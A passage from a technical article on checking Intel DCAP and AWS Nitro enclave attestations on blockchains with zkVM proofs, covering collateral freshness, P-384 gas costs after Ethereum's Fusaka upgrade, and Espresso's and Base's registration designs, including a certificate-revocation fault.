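| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In April 2026, the standard channel still served number 18 while the early channel served number 21. Fourth-generation Xeon servers needed a new BIOS to fix INTEL-SA-01313, one of the flaws behind number 20. A server that lacked only this fix would have been out of date under the early edition from 12 August 2025, but up to date under the standard edition for another year. A prover who downloaded the standard files just before they changed could have used them for 30 more days, until about thirteen months after Intel disclosed the flaw. Throughout that time, a contract that checked only the window would have accepted the proof.

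zkDCAP therefore also writes the TCB evaluation data number to the journal, and the contract compares it with the minimum that it accepts. The collateral contains the number twice, in the TCB info and in the quoting enclave identity. Intel raises it in both at the same time, so two different numbers mean that the files come from different editions. A prover might combine the newest TCB info with an old identity file that still rates an outdated quoting enclave as current. The guest program reports the lower of the two numbers, which exposes the mixture.

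If the latest number were fixed in the contract's code, it would soon be out of date, since Intel (2026) disclosed more flaws in its TDX module in August 2026 and may well raise the number again. The LCP client instead keeps a number that operators can update. According to datachainlab, one operator who continuously fetches Intel's latest data is enough to force all the others to use it. If no operator does this, the number doesn't change and the contract continues to accept old rules.

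Automata offers another source, a contract that stores Intel's signed list of numbers. It checks Intel's signature on each upload and rejects any list older than the one it holds. Other contracts can read from it the early number, which is the highest on the list, or the standard number, which is the highest whose update is at least twelve months old. It keeps separate lists for SGX and TDX, which is useful because an edition such as 21 may cover only one of them.

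Requiring the newest number can exclude honest operators. On the day of a disclosure, most of the machines that need the fix will not have it, and Intel's *Platform TCB* notes that cloud providers need time to patch a fleet. The newest data can also be wrong. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel reported that the early data for number 19 required a BIOS update for some machines when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. A contract that required number 19 at that time would have rejected machines that had the fix.

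A contract can set its minimum edition of the rules between those served by the two channels, because Intel's server now accepts requests for a specific edition by number. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, by Scott_R_Intel, describes a case where this helps. If two updates follow each other within twelve months, the early channel serves the rules of the later one, while the standard channel still serves the rules from before both. A user can now get the rules of the earlier update by requesting their number. A contract could therefore give operators, say, three months to move to each new edition, and provers could still obtain files that meet its minimum.

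### A worked example

The dates and numbers in this example are invented. A prover collects four pieces of collateral. The latest number the contract has recorded is 31.

| Collateral | Valid from | Valid until | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB info | 3 June | 3 July | 31 |
| Quoting enclave identity | 5 June | 5 July | 31 |
| PCK revocation list | 10 June | 10 July | none |
| Root revocation list | 20 January | 20 January next year | none |

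The latest start is 10 June and the earliest end is 3 July, so the journal contains that window and the number 31. If the prover submits the proof on 24 June, both checks pass and the contract goes on to the rest of the journal.

If the prover waits until 4 July, the contract rejects the same proof because the TCB info expired the day before, though the other three files are still valid. The prover has to download new TCB info and generate a new proof, but can reuse the quote.

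Now suppose that the server lacks the patches that came with numbers 30 and 31. On 12 June its operator downloads the TCB info from the standard channel, which still serves number 29, and keeps the other three files. The new file is valid from 12 June to 12 July, so the window runs from 12 June to 5 July. The operator submits the proof on 24 June, inside the window, and the status in the journal is "UpToDate". The contract rejects the proof only because the lowest number is 29. The window closes two days later than the honest proof's, so this proof would look better if judged by dates alone.

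### What the contract has to read

A valid proof shows that zkDCAP produced the journal, but the contract must still check the journal's contents. Each field it skips leaves a gap in the verification.

| Journal field | Content | Result if the contract skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Output version | Version of the journal's format | It may misread the other fields |
| Quote version and enclave type | Format of the quote; SGX or TDX | It may read the measurement or report data from the wrong position |
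| TCB status | Verdict on the machine's patches | Outdated machines pass |
| Lowest TCB evaluation data number | Edition of Intel's rules | Machines pass under superseded rules |
| Hardware model code (FMSPC) | Processor family and platform | It cannot exclude a particular model |
| Root certificate hash | Keccak-256 hash of the root certificate | Forged quotes pass |
| Validity window | Overlap of the validity periods | Expired collateral passes |
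| Quote body | Measurement, attributes and report data | Any enclave passes |
| Advisory IDs | Intel's security advisories for this machine | It cannot tell which weaknesses apply |

Failing to check the root certificate hash has the worst consequences. The prover supplies the root certificate with the rest of the collateral, and the guest program reports its hash without checking that the certificate is Intel's. A forger who starts from their own root also chooses the dates and the TCB evaluation data number, so both freshness checks pass along with the signatures. Only comparing the reported hash with that of Intel's real root certificate catches the forgery, and datachainlab says that the verifier must do this. Building Intel's root key into the guest program would remove this risk, but the developers would have to publish a new program, with a new identifier, if Intel ever replaced the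 root.

Intel defines seven values for the status field, so a contract needs a policy for handling them. "Revoked" means that the platform is not trustworthy, and "OutOfDate" means that it lacks required patches. "SWHardeningNeeded", which means that the enclave's code may have to work around a hardware weakness, is harder to judge. A contract can accept this status safely only for measurements whose code contains the workaround, so it has to check the status and the measurement together.

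Advisory IDs help with such decisions because a contract could accept "SWHardeningNeeded" when its developers have already dealt with the advisories, and reject it when a new one appears. Intel's sample policies include lists of allowed and forbidden advisories. Another sample policy accepts an outdated machine for seven months after the date of its TCB level. A contract that uses zkDCAP can't copy that policy, because the journal contains the status but not the date of the TCB level.

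The list of advisories may also be incomplete. In 2025 Intel acknowledged that its quote verification library could leave out advisories about the TDX module, although the status was still correct. Intel changed its data to compensate, but the list remained too short when the TDX module was out of date and the rest of the machine was not. Version 1.24 of the software, from late 2025, fixed the fault. Intel (2026) later reported in a security advisory that versions 1.14 to 1.23 omitted security-relevant information, apparently because of the same fault. Since zkDCAP follows the logic of Intel's library, its users should check whether it also omits advisories, and no contract should take an empty list to mean that no advisories apply.

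One entry on the list, INTEL-DOC-10000, marks the end of a processor's regular security updates rather than a flaw. Intel returns it from the first update after support ends, but describes this only for requests for the early edition or the newest number. A prover who uses the standard edition may therefore hide that a machine is no longer supported, which is another reason to check the number.

A contract that doesn't check the measurement in the quote body will accept a quote from an enclave the attacker wrote and ran on a genuine, fully patched machine. The body also contains the attributes, which show whether the enclave is in debug mode, and the report data, which for LCP must tie the quote to the key the contract is about to register. If the contract checks the measurement but takes the key from elsewhere in the transaction, an attacker can submit someone else's genuine quote with the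 attacker's own key.

### Checking the collateral in the contract instead

In a project with a store like Automata's, the guest program could skip five of the ten signature checks, because the store's contracts have already checked Intel's signatures on the collateral. The program would still have to parse and hash the files.

zkDCAP does all the work in the guest program, and its contract needs only a few stored values: the program identifier, the hash of Intel's root certificate, the lowest acceptable number and the approved measurements. Every prover brings the files. A project can therefore deploy it on a new blockchain without arranging for anyone to upload collateral there, and one prover's expired files do not affect anybody else's proofs, as a missed upload to a shared store does.

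The store has an advantage when Intel revokes a machine. Suppose that, in the example above, Intel publishes a new revocation list on 15 June that names the server's PCK certificate. A prover can keep using the 10 June list, and zkDCAP's contract will accept the proof until 3 July. The TCB evaluation data number doesn't help, because it covers the TCB info and the enclave identities but not the revocation lists. With a store, the contract can reject the old list as soon as someone uploads the new one. That upload may also invalidate the proofs of honest users who started with the old list a few minutes earlier.

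A project could close most of this gap in zkDCAP without a store by having its contract require a minimum time before the window closes. If at least 27 days must remain, every 30-day file, including the revocation list, is at most three days old. Requiring that the window opened recently, say within the past three days, would be weaker. The window opens on the latest of the files' start dates, so a prover could meet that rule with a new TCB info and an old revocation list. The contract could not check the revocation list's own start date, because the journal does not contain it.

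### The age of the quote and the age of the proof

A quote can be old even when the collateral used to verify it is new, and zkDCAP's journal has no field for the quote's age because SGX and TDX quotes do not contain a time. If an operator saves a quote in January and generates a proof from it in June with June's collateral, the window and the number will both be correct. The collateral then shows how Intel rates in June the patch level that the machine had in January. It does not show that the enclave still exists or that nobody has extracted its key since.

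The enclave has to put evidence of the quote's age in its report data. A verifier with a direct connection can send the enclave a random number to include there. A contract cannot easily do this for each enclave, but the enclave can include the hash of a recent block instead. Nobody can predict a block's hash, so the quote must be newer than the block. Ethereum contracts can look up the hashes of the last 256 blocks directly, which covers about 51 minutes. That is long enough for a proof that takes a few minutes, but not for one that takes hours.

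If report data has to hold both a key and a block hash, the enclave can store a hash of the two, and the prover sends the originals to the contract. Nitro documents contain a signed time of issue, and Base's contract, for example, limits their age to 60 minutes.

A proof generated today can be based on an old quote, so its date doesn't show whether its information about the machine or Intel's rules is current. Security depends on how long a contract accepts a proof and whether it accepts the same one twice. Anyone can copy a proof from a public transaction. Suppose a contract registers an enclave key, the operator learns that the key has leaked, and the contract's owner deletes it. If the contract still accepts proofs of that age, an attacker can submit the original proof again and restore the key. The contract can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted keys or recording which quotes it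 has already used.

A registered key, like a key in Jovay's cache, stays valid after the collateral behind it expires unless the contract sets an expiry date for the key. If the key expired at the end of the window, the operator would have to prove the machine's status again about once a month. Whether to re-evaluate old quotes under later rules is a separate question for an auditor.

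## AWS Nitro documents: proving cost from Marlin's prototype to Espresso's rollups

Amazon's Nitro documents include their time of issue, which Intel's quotes lack, but they cost far more to check on a blockchain. Ethereum has a cheap built-in operation for P-256 signatures, but none for P-384 or SHA-384, which AWS uses to sign and hash the documents.

A verifier that already holds AWS's root key has five signatures left to check for a Nitro document, compared with up to ten in a DCAP check, so the number of signatures does not explain the proving cost. leanthebean (2026), in *Add hinted P-384 Nitro attestation verification for Fusaka*, a change to the Nitro contracts of the rollup Base, goes through the five in order: the certificates for a region, a zone, an instance and the signing key, and then the document.

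### P-384 in a contract

Ethereum's virtual machine calculates with 256-bit words, so a contract has to split each 384-bit number across two words and handle the carries itself. The contract also needs its own code for SHA-384.

Marlin, which runs a marketplace for enclaves called Oyster, wrote such a contract by adapting libraries that combined P-384 with SHA-256. According to Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations*, the first version used 400 million gas, and optimisation reduced this to 150 million and then to less than 70 million. Marlin also split the work into two stages. A transaction can verify one certificate using 12 to 13 million gas, and the result can be reused for any later document whose chain contains that certificate. Verifying the document's own signature then uses less than 20 million.

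Another set of contracts, *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator*, needed around 63 million gas to verify a document when it had verified none of the certificates before, or 12.6 million per signature, which is close to Marlin's figure. Espresso's rollups, described below, started from the same 63 million.

### Marlin's zkVM prototype, 2024

Marlin also tried the check in RISC Zero's zkVM. Marlin's *Attestation verifier PoC using Risczero* covers a guest program that verified only the COSE envelope, meaning the one signature over the document. According to Marlin's index, the forum thread about the attempt was last active in October 2024, so the timings are old and of little use for estimating what a proof takes today.

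| Hardware or added step | Time |
|---|---|
| 8-core Ryzen 7 desktop processor | about 2.5 hours |
| Server with two Xeon 6544Y processors | about 22 minutes |
| RTX 4000 graphics card | about 3 minutes |
| H100 graphics card | about 2.5 minutes |
| With the Groth16 wrap added | about 5.5 minutes |

The H100 was sixty times faster than the desktop processor, but barely faster than the RTX 4000, a much cheaper card. One signature was apparently too small a job for the H100, since Marlin noted that the prover kept it fully busy only in bursts and used a little over 10 GB of its memory.

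A later version did the minimum verification required for a whole document in about 15 minutes. Marlin did not name the hardware for that run, but the time roughly matches an estimate from the earlier graphics card figures, with 2.5 minutes for each of five signatures and about 3 minutes for the wrap. The developer thought the approach practical even if a full implementation took an hour.

Marlin's finished verifier reduced proving time by performing fewer checks. *Attestation Verifier*, a copy of it kept by the staking company Kiln, accepts only the document formats that AWS uses, so it may reject a document that is valid in theory. It also ignores certificate extensions, including the one that states whether a certificate's owner may issue further certificates. Ignoring this extension adds little risk here, since anyone who holds the signing key at the end of AWS's chain can already sign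 any document.

The program writes the root public key to the journal, along with the document's time, its first three measurements, the enclave's key and the user data. A contract must check that the root key matches AWS's real one, for the same reason that Datachain's contract must check the hash of Intel's root. According to Kiln, proving even this trimmed program could take hours without a graphics card.

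### What drives proving time

Marlin's prototype was slow mainly because the zkVM had to run P-384 arithmetic as ordinary instructions. RISC Zero's virtual processor has 32-bit registers, so a 384-bit number fills twelve registers and a 256-bit number fills eight. Schoolbook multiplication of two 384-bit numbers therefore takes 144 small multiplications, compared with 64 for two 256-bit numbers. The scalars in a P-384 check are also 50% longer, so the check needs about 3.4 times the arithmetic of a P-256 check. Each instruction adds a row to the trace that the prover must commit to.

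zkVM developers reduce this work with precompiles. In a zkVM, a precompile is a separate circuit for one operation, with its own table and its own equations, and the guest program calls it in place of thousands of ordinary instructions. RISC Zero's *Precompiles* compares these circuits to the special instructions for encryption in ordinary processors. They exist for SHA-256, RSA, elliptic curves and modular multiplication. A developer usually gets them by swapping a standard cryptography library for a patched copy, without rewriting the program.

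Succinct reported that its precompiles for the bn254 curve cut one pairing, an operation that Groth16 verifiers rely on, from 155 million cycles to 6.6 million. They cut multiplying a point by a number from 1.86 million cycles to 142,000.

P-384 has largely missed out on this acceleration. In late 2026, Succinct's *Precompiles* listed patched libraries for P-256, Ethereum's own curve and several others in SP1 version 6.10.0, but none for P-384. RISC Zero's list also lacked one. Both lists include BLS12-381, a curve over a 381-bit field, so the size of the numbers is not the obstacle. SHA-384 belongs to the SHA-2 family, but the patched SHA-2 library may not speed it up much, because the accelerated calls that Succinct documents are for SHA-256, which works on smaller words. Developers can fill such gaps themselves. RISC Zero has let applications define their own precompiles, including ones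 for elliptic-curve operations, since version 1.2, which was released after Marlin's tests.

Cycle counts, however, don't reliably predict proving time. For *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Lin Oshitani of the research firm Nethermind timed individual Ethereum operations in SP1 and RISC Zero on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. Within one operation, twice the cycles took about twice the time, but the time per cycle varied widely between operations. In SP1, an addition on bn254 took about 930 nanoseconds per cycle, and a trivial stack operation about 63. A precompile that cuts cycles twentyfold may therefore cut the time by much less. Proving time also depends on the zkVM, since RISC Zero proved SHA-256 about ten times faster than SP1 but Keccak, Ethereum's usual hash, about twelve times slower.

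The Groth16 wrap adds proving work that does not shrink with the guest program. In Marlin's prototype, the wrap took longer than proving the signature on the H100. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, likewise found that wrapping a zkVM proof of a small computation takes a lot of proving work. They also found that GPUs help most once a job is large enough to spread the fixed setup. A single attestation is a small job, so both findings apply to it.

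### Times and prices in 2026

Most projects now buy proofs from a network of provers instead of running their own GPUs. In early 2026, Espresso's developers put the price of one Nitro proof at about 0.3 PROVE (the token of Succinct's network), or 13 cents.

The median price on Boundless, a competing market for RISC Zero proofs, is $0.04 per billion cycles, about 73% less than when the market launched. At that rate, Espresso's thirteen cents would buy more than three billion cycles, while the 11.8 million cycles that Bak counted for a short certificate chain with P-256 signatures would cost about a twentieth of a cent. The comparison is rough because the two markets price their work differently, but it leaves two explanations for Espresso's price. Either P-384 without a precompile still takes a great many cycles, or most of the price covers the wrap and other fixed costs.

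The best 2026 evidence of proving time is a timeout in Newton Protocol's *newton-core 0.4.16*. The software requests an SP1 proof about a Nitro document, with the Groth16 wrap, from Succinct's network and stops waiting after 600 seconds. This suggests that its developers expect a proof within ten minutes, whereas Marlin's minimal check took about fifteen in 2024. Their program also accepts the hashes of intermediate certificates that a contract has already stored, which reduces the number of cycles.

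Newton Protocol's software makes unusual use of the proof, to show that an attestation is invalid. When a check fails, the guest program writes "invalid" to the journal instead of aborting. A challenger pays for a proof only after spotting a bad document, so proofs are rare and the average cost is small. The proof must be tied to the document in dispute, because anyone can produce an invalid document by changing a byte. The guest program verifies a binding to a task and to a hash of the response, and the contract needs to compare both with its own records.

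### How Fusaka ended the direct check

The same Fusaka upgrade that made P-256 checks cheap made P-384 checks in a contract nearly impossible. Two changes combined to do this.

The upgrade capped each transaction at 16,777,216 gas. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed the cap in *EIP-7825*, partly because a single transaction could until then fill a whole block. In *Fusaka Update*, Wahrstätter (2025) told developers who relied on very large transactions to check their contracts against it. The cap ruled out a 63-million-gas check in one transaction, but developers could have coped if the cap had been the only change. They could already verify certificates one at a time, at 12 to 13 million gas each, and only the final step, for which Marlin gave a ceiling of 20 million, might have needed to use less gas.

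The other change raised the price of MODEXP, Ethereum's precompile for raising a large number to a power modulo another number. Contracts use it for division, because dividing by a number *b* modulo a prime *m* means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *b* modulo *m*. ECDSA verification repeatedly needs such inverses, and each equals *b* to the power *m* − 2, modulo *m*. With P-384, the three inputs *b*, *m* − 2 and *m* are each 48 bytes long.

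Sobczak, Moraczyński and Maceo (2025), in *EIP-7883*, argued that MODEXP was underpriced for the work that it causes. Under the old formula, the price was a measure of the numbers' size multiplied by a measure of the exponent's length, divided by three. Their draft doubled the size measure for numbers longer than 32 bytes and doubled the weight of each exponent byte beyond the 32nd. The final version also tripled the general calculation, according to Base's documentation, which cancels the division by three. For one P-384 inverse this gives:

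> before Fusaka: 36 × (8 × 16 + 255) ÷ 3 = 4,596 gas
>
> after Fusaka: 72 × (16 × 16 + 255) = 36,792 gas

The gas cost of an inverse therefore rose eightfold. A signature check needs hundreds of inverses, roughly one for each step of the point arithmetic. In Base's version, leanthebean measured about 27,400 bytes of inverses for one signature, or about 570 inverses at 48 bytes each. These would have cost about 2.6 million gas per signature before the upgrade and about 21 million after it. One signature's inverses alone now exceed the cap, so verifying the certificates in separate transactions no longer helps.

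The gas needed to compute the inverses for all five signatures rose from about 13 million to 105 million. If the 63-million-gas contract computed the same number of inverses, its check would now use about 155 million gas. The current version of *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator* also attributes the old flow no longer fitting in a block to the MODEXP repricing.

Sobczak and colleagues had expected minimal impact on real applications, but verifying P-384 signatures in a contract was evidently one of the exceptions. Rollups that copy Ethereum's rules inherited the problem, and Base adopted both changes. Developers could have the caller calculate the inverses, as Base later did, or move the whole check into a zkVM.

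### Espresso's rollups

Espresso, a company whose network confirms transactions for rollups, chose to verify Nitro attestation documents in a zkVM. In a rollup, a program called the batch poster collects transactions and sends them in batches to the chain where the rollup settles. Espresso runs this program in a Nitro enclave so that a contract can accept batches only from the approved code.

When the batch poster starts, it generates a key inside the enclave and attests that key once instead of attesting every batch. The contract then checks only the key's signatures, which Espresso's engineering documentation describes as cheaper to verify than a full attestation. The poster also holds a second key, for the rollup's sequencer, which shows who sent a batch but not what code produced it.

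Before Fusaka, Espresso verified the attestation directly in contracts. Its new process, according to Espresso's *ZK Attestation Verification*, works as follows:

1. The batch poster requests an attestation document and sends it to a verifier service.
2. The service passes the document to Automata's toolkit for Nitro, which gathers the other inputs and requests a proof from Succinct's network.
3. The network's provers run the check in SP1 and return the proof, which the service hands to the batch poster.
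4. The batch poster submits the proof to Ethereum with its other batch data, and Automata's contract verifies it with the help of Succinct's.

The gas used to verify an attestation fell from about 63 million to about 260,000, a factor of 240. The lower figure is close to Automata's 2024 figure for an SP1 proof of an Intel quote, as expected, since both are Groth16 proofs.

Espresso names two new trust dependencies, Succinct's network and Automata's toolkit. If SP1 is sound, a failure of the network delays the batch poster but does not cause a false proof to be accepted. A mistake in Automata's guest program, however, could admit a false attestation. The contracts on Ethereum are a third dependency, since whoever controls them can change which programs and proofs they accept.

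Each rollup, or the company that hosts it, must also run the verifier service and hold PROVE tokens. A poster that restarts with an empty token balance cannot get a proof for its new key.

### The January 2026 cost table

Espresso compared the two designs using prices from 8 January 2026: 0.53 gwei for gas, $3,091.47 for ether and $0.4349 for a PROVE token. Its results do not exactly match what those prices give.

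| Cost per attestation | Espresso's table | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct check, 63 million gas | $93 | $103 |
| Gas for verifying the proof | $0.40 | $0.43 |
| 0.3 PROVE | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Total with a proof | $0.53 | $0.56 |

The gap of $10 in the first row comes from rounding. The direct check costs 0.0334 ether, which Espresso rounded to 0.03 before converting to dollars. The table also lists 270,000 gas for the proof, but the ether amount next to it matches the 260,000 given elsewhere. With 270,000 gas, the total would be $0.57. The proof is still about 185 times cheaper than the direct check by the recalculated figures, and about 175 times cheaper by Espresso's.

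More importantly, the $93 is hypothetical because it applies January's gas price to the gas that the check used before Fusaka. Under the new rules, the check would have used an estimated 155 million gas and cost about $250, and it would not have fit in a transaction.

Gas prices and token prices affect a proof's cost differently. The figures below hold ether and token prices at their 8 January levels and vary only the gas price.

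| Gas price | Direct check at 63 million gas | Gas for the proof | PROVE | Total with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 gwei | $9.74 | $0.04 | $0.13 | $0.17 |
| 0.53 gwei | $103.22 | $0.43 | $0.13 | $0.56 |
| 5 gwei | $973.81 | $4.02 | $0.13 | $4.15 |

The PROVE token accounts for most of the total cost when gas is cheap, but little of it when gas is expensive. At January's gas price, PROVE would have had to rise from 43 cents to about $1.42 for the proof to cost as much as the gas. Even at its old usage of 63 million gas, the direct check would have been cheaper only at gas prices below about 0.0007 gwei.

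A rollup's yearly cost depends more on how often it needs a new attestation than on either price. Espresso requests one after every code update and every restart, because the enclave loses its key when it stops. At $0.56 each, one attestation a week costs about $29 a year and one a day about $203. Without the key inside the enclave, the poster would have to attest every batch. At one batch every five minutes, that would cost about $58,000 a year, and each batch would have to wait for its proof.

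Espresso plans to stop requiring a new attestation after a restart. This would save little money, but the poster could resume work without waiting for a prover. Espresso would presumably have to preserve the key across restarts, so users would also rely on whatever protects the stored copy.

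## Base: registration by proof, a revocation fault, and a return to direct checking

Base, the rollup that Coinbase incubated, attests a key once and afterwards checks only that key's signatures, as Espresso does. From May 2026 it verified each attestation with a zkVM proof. About four months later it went back to checking attestations in contracts on Ethereum, although this uses far more gas.

The proof-based design came with Azul, an upgrade that changed how Base reports its state to Ethereum. Base says Azul activated on its main network on 28 May 2026, while The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that the new proof system was live there by 21 May.

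Users who withdraw funds from Base to Ethereum rely on a checkpoint, a hash that summarises Base's state after a fixed number of blocks. According to Base's *Proof System*, a checkpoint can be supported by a Nitro enclave that re-executes the blocks and signs the result, or by a zkVM proof of the execution. A checkpoint becomes final after seven days with one kind of support and after one day with both. Until then, anyone can dispute an enclave's result with a zkVM proof and win the bond behind it. An attacker who gets a key into the registry therefore still needs a false checkpoint to go unchallenged for a week.

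### Attest a key once, then accept its signatures

Base's enclave generates a key pair when it starts, using random numbers from the Nitro hardware. According to Base's *TEE Prover*, the private key never leaves the enclave. The enclave also reads PCR0, the hash of its own image, and hashes PCR0 with Keccak-256. This section calls the result the image hash.

Base runs a service outside the enclaves, called the registrar, that requests an attestation document containing the public key. If the document passes verification, a registry contract on Ethereum stores the key's address with the image hash.

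After registration, each checkpoint needs only a signature from the enclave. The enclave re-executes the checkpoint's blocks and signs only if its result matches the claimed one. The signed message contains the starting and ending states, the range of blocks, a hash of the chain's configuration, the address that will submit the result, and the image hash. A contract on Ethereum recovers the signer's address from the signature and looks it up in the registry.

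The saving comes from changing curves. AWS signs attestations on P-384, but Base's enclaves sign checkpoints on secp256k1, whose signatures Ethereum checks for 3,000 gas. The P-384 verification happens only once per enclave, however many checkpoints the enclave signs.

The contract relies on the enclave's code for everything that happens after registration. The enclave has no network connection and gets all its data from the host machine, which it does not trust. When it requests data by hash, it recomputes the hash of what it receives, so the host cannot substitute different data.

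The main difficulty with the pattern is that circumstances change after registration. Base may find a flaw in the image, AWS may revoke a certificate, or the machine may shut down, but the key stays in the registry until someone removes it or a later check rejects it.

The registrar checks AWS for which machines are running and removes the keys of those that have shut down. A network outage can look the same as a shutdown. In the proof-era version of Base's *Registrar*, the service skipped the removal if it could reach half of the machines or fewer. With 20 machines, it could have lost contact with nine and still removed their keys. In the current version, the service removes nothing while the state of any machine is unclear, and it keeps a missing machine's keys for a grace period.

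### The proof and its journal

In the first design, the registrar used a RISC Zero guest program to check the attestation document of each enclave whose key was not yet in the registry. It usually bought the proof on the Boundless market, but could use RISC Zero's Bonsai service or its own prover if the market failed. Each request specified the program identifier that the proof had to carry, so a prover could not fulfil the request with a proof about another program.

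The contract then checked the proof and read the journal. Base's *Proof Contracts* sets out most of the checks below.

| Journal field | Content | What the contracts did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The guest program's verdict | Required success |
| Certificate hashes and expiry dates | The chain from AWS's root to the signing key | Compared the first hash with AWS's root and rejected expired certificates |
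| Trusted prefix length | How many certificates, counted from the root, the guest took as already verified | Looked up that many in the contract's records |
| Timestamp | The time that the hypervisor wrote in the document | Required it to be in the past and less than 60 minutes old |
| Public key | The enclave's key | Derived the address to register |
| PCRs | The enclave's measurements | Stored the hash of PCR0 with the address |
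| Nonce | The registrar's random number | Nothing |
| User data and module ID | Optional data and the enclave's identifier | Nothing |

The registry accepts new keys only from its owner or manager, so an outsider could not register a key even with a valid proof. Base's operator also needed a valid proof, but the owner could get around this requirement by replacing the root certificate and the program identifier that the contract accepted.

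The age limit ran from when AWS's hypervisor issued the document, so proving time counted against it. The registrar discarded any document older than 3,300 seconds, which left five minutes before the limit to get the transaction into a block. A ten-minute proof would have left 45 minutes for everything else before the registrar's cutoff.

The registrar derived each Boundless request number from the key's address and an attempt counter, to avoid wasting a proof if it restarted in the middle of a purchase. After a restart, it could recalculate the numbers, look for a request under each, and collect a finished proof or wait for one in progress.

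The registrar also generated a random 32-byte nonce for each machine and put it in the attestation request. The enclave could not have known the nonce beforehand, so a document that contained it was new. The journal carried the nonce, but the contracts judged the document's age by its timestamp, which was sufficient because AWS signs it.

Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of these contracts, found that the registry could accept a document for up to an hour after one of its certificates expired. The guest program checked the certificates against the time in the document, so a document obtained just before the expiry would still pass. Coinbase documented the gap. The later code also compares the expiry dates in the journal with the current block's time, which should close it.

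### The image check happens at use

The contract that verifies checkpoint signatures accepted a signature only if the image hash stored with the signer's address matched the one specified in the current checkpoint rules. Neither the registrar nor the registry had checked which image the enclave ran.

This order lets Base replace its enclave software without a gap. Suppose the enclaves run image A and Base wants to switch to image B on Wednesday. On Monday, Base starts enclaves with image B on the same machines, and the registrar registers their keys. Signatures from these keys fail until Wednesday because the contract still expects A's hash. When Base changes the expected hash, B's keys start working and A's keys stop at the same moment, so nobody has to delete the old keys first.

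Cantina found that in an earlier version of the contracts, removing an image from the owner's list of allowed images left its keys valid. The verifier checked that the image stored with the signing key matched the one the calling contract named, but not whether that image was still on the list. If Base had removed an image because of a security flaw, enclaves running it could have continued to sign. Keys from the first registration would also have remained active if Base later put the image back.

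Cantina rated the fault medium severity, the only one of its eleven findings above informational. Coinbase deleted the list. The contract now reads the expected hash from the checkpoint rules whenever it checks a signature, so Base has to change it in only one place.

Cantina also questioned the use of PCR0 alone to identify an image. AWS calculates PCR0 over the kernel, its command line and the ramdisks (the archives that hold the enclave's files) in sequence, without marking where one part ends and the next begins. Someone could in theory move bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0. PCR1 and PCR2 cover the two groups of ramdisks separately, so a contract that compared all three values would detect the change. Nobody has shown that the weakness is exploitable, partly because the archive format restricts the effect of moving bytes. Coinbase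 acknowledged the finding and kept the PCR0 check.

### A revoked certificate that became trusted again

The journal's trusted prefix length saves proving work. Several certificates link AWS's root to the document, and many documents share them. After a proof verified one of these certificates, the contract cached its hash and expiry date. In a later proof, the guest program could skip checking that certificate's signature and count it in the trusted prefix, and the contract would confirm that the cache still listed it.

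The cache also served as the record of revocations. To revoke a certificate, the owner or an account with the revoker role set its entry to zero. A later proof that counted the certificate as trusted would then fail.

Base's registrar, however, always set the prefix length to 1, so it counted only the root as trusted. *production registrar s default trusted certs prefix 1 voids revokecert*, report 75608 to the bug-bounty platform Immunefi, describes the consequence. The guest program verified every certificate below the root, so the contract did not look any of them up. After accepting the proof, the contract wrote them all into the cache with the expiry dates from the journal, including any that the operator had revoked.

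Suppose the cache lists an intermediate certificate as valid until 20 June. On 1 June the operator revokes it, which sets its entry to zero. On 2 June an ordinary enclave starts, with a chain that includes the same certificate. The registrar buys a proof and submits it. The contract compares the root with its records, checks that the certificate has not expired, and accepts the proof. This resets the entry to 20 June and undoes the revocation, without any attacker being involved.

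The proof in this example is correct. AWS's root did sign the certificate above the intermediate one, every signature below it is genuine, and no certificate has expired. Revocation is a later decision to stop relying on these facts, and the guest program did not receive a revocation list. The DCAP check differs because its collateral includes signed revocation lists.

The contract should have enforced the revocation, but it had no way to record it permanently. A zero in the cache could mean either that the operator had revoked a certificate or that nobody had ever submitted it. The reporter confirmed in a test that, with a longer prefix, the contract would have looked up the intermediate certificate and rejected it. Moving more of the verification into the proof removed the only step that checked for the revocation.

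The registrar also did not read the contract's own revocation records. It could check AWS's published revocation lists, but it carried on if it could not fetch them. An operator revokes a certificate by hand mainly when they suspect a problem before AWS has published anything, and until AWS did, the registrar would have kept submitting documents that depended on that certificate.

According to the Immunefi report, Cantina had already mentioned that revoked certificates could become trusted again. Cantina rated the issue informational because only a trusted party could add certificates, and Coinbase responded with a comment in the code. That party was the registrar, whose default setting caused the problem.

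The reporter argued for high severity because someone who held the revoked authority's private key could have had their own enclave key registered. Base's developers rated the fault low. The developer leopoldjoy, in *feat(NitroEnclaveVerifier): durable on-chain certificate revocation [non-urgent, post-Multiproving]*, called the repair hardening that could wait until after Azul, and wrote that there was no known way to exploit the fault in production. The low rating is reasonable for the risk of theft, since an attacker would have needed a stolen AWS authority key and a false checkpoint that nobody challenged. But it understates the effect on the operator, whose emergency control could stop working at the next routine registration.

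### The durable revocation list

The repair stores revoked certificates in a new list that writes to the cache do not change. The contract checks this list wherever it might otherwise trust a certificate. Only the owner can remove a certificate from the list, and doing so does not restore its cache entry. To restore the entry, someone must submit a new valid proof that includes the certificate.

The registrar also changed. Before it buys a proof, it reads the contract's list and refuses any document whose chain contains a revoked certificate. It then checks AWS's published lists. The order matters because AWS may eventually drop an old entry from its list, while the contract's entry stays until the owner removes it. The registrar continues if it cannot reach the contract's list or AWS's servers, which keeps registration available during an outage but weakens the check.

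Base's documents conflict on whether the contract had a durable revocation list while registration still used proofs. The registrar's specification from that time treats the list as part of the contract. *Proof Contracts*, which covers the same system, still describes the old behaviour, in which a later successful proof can restore a revoked certificate. leopoldjoy designed the registrar's change to work with either version of the contract. The contracts that replaced the proof include a durable list.

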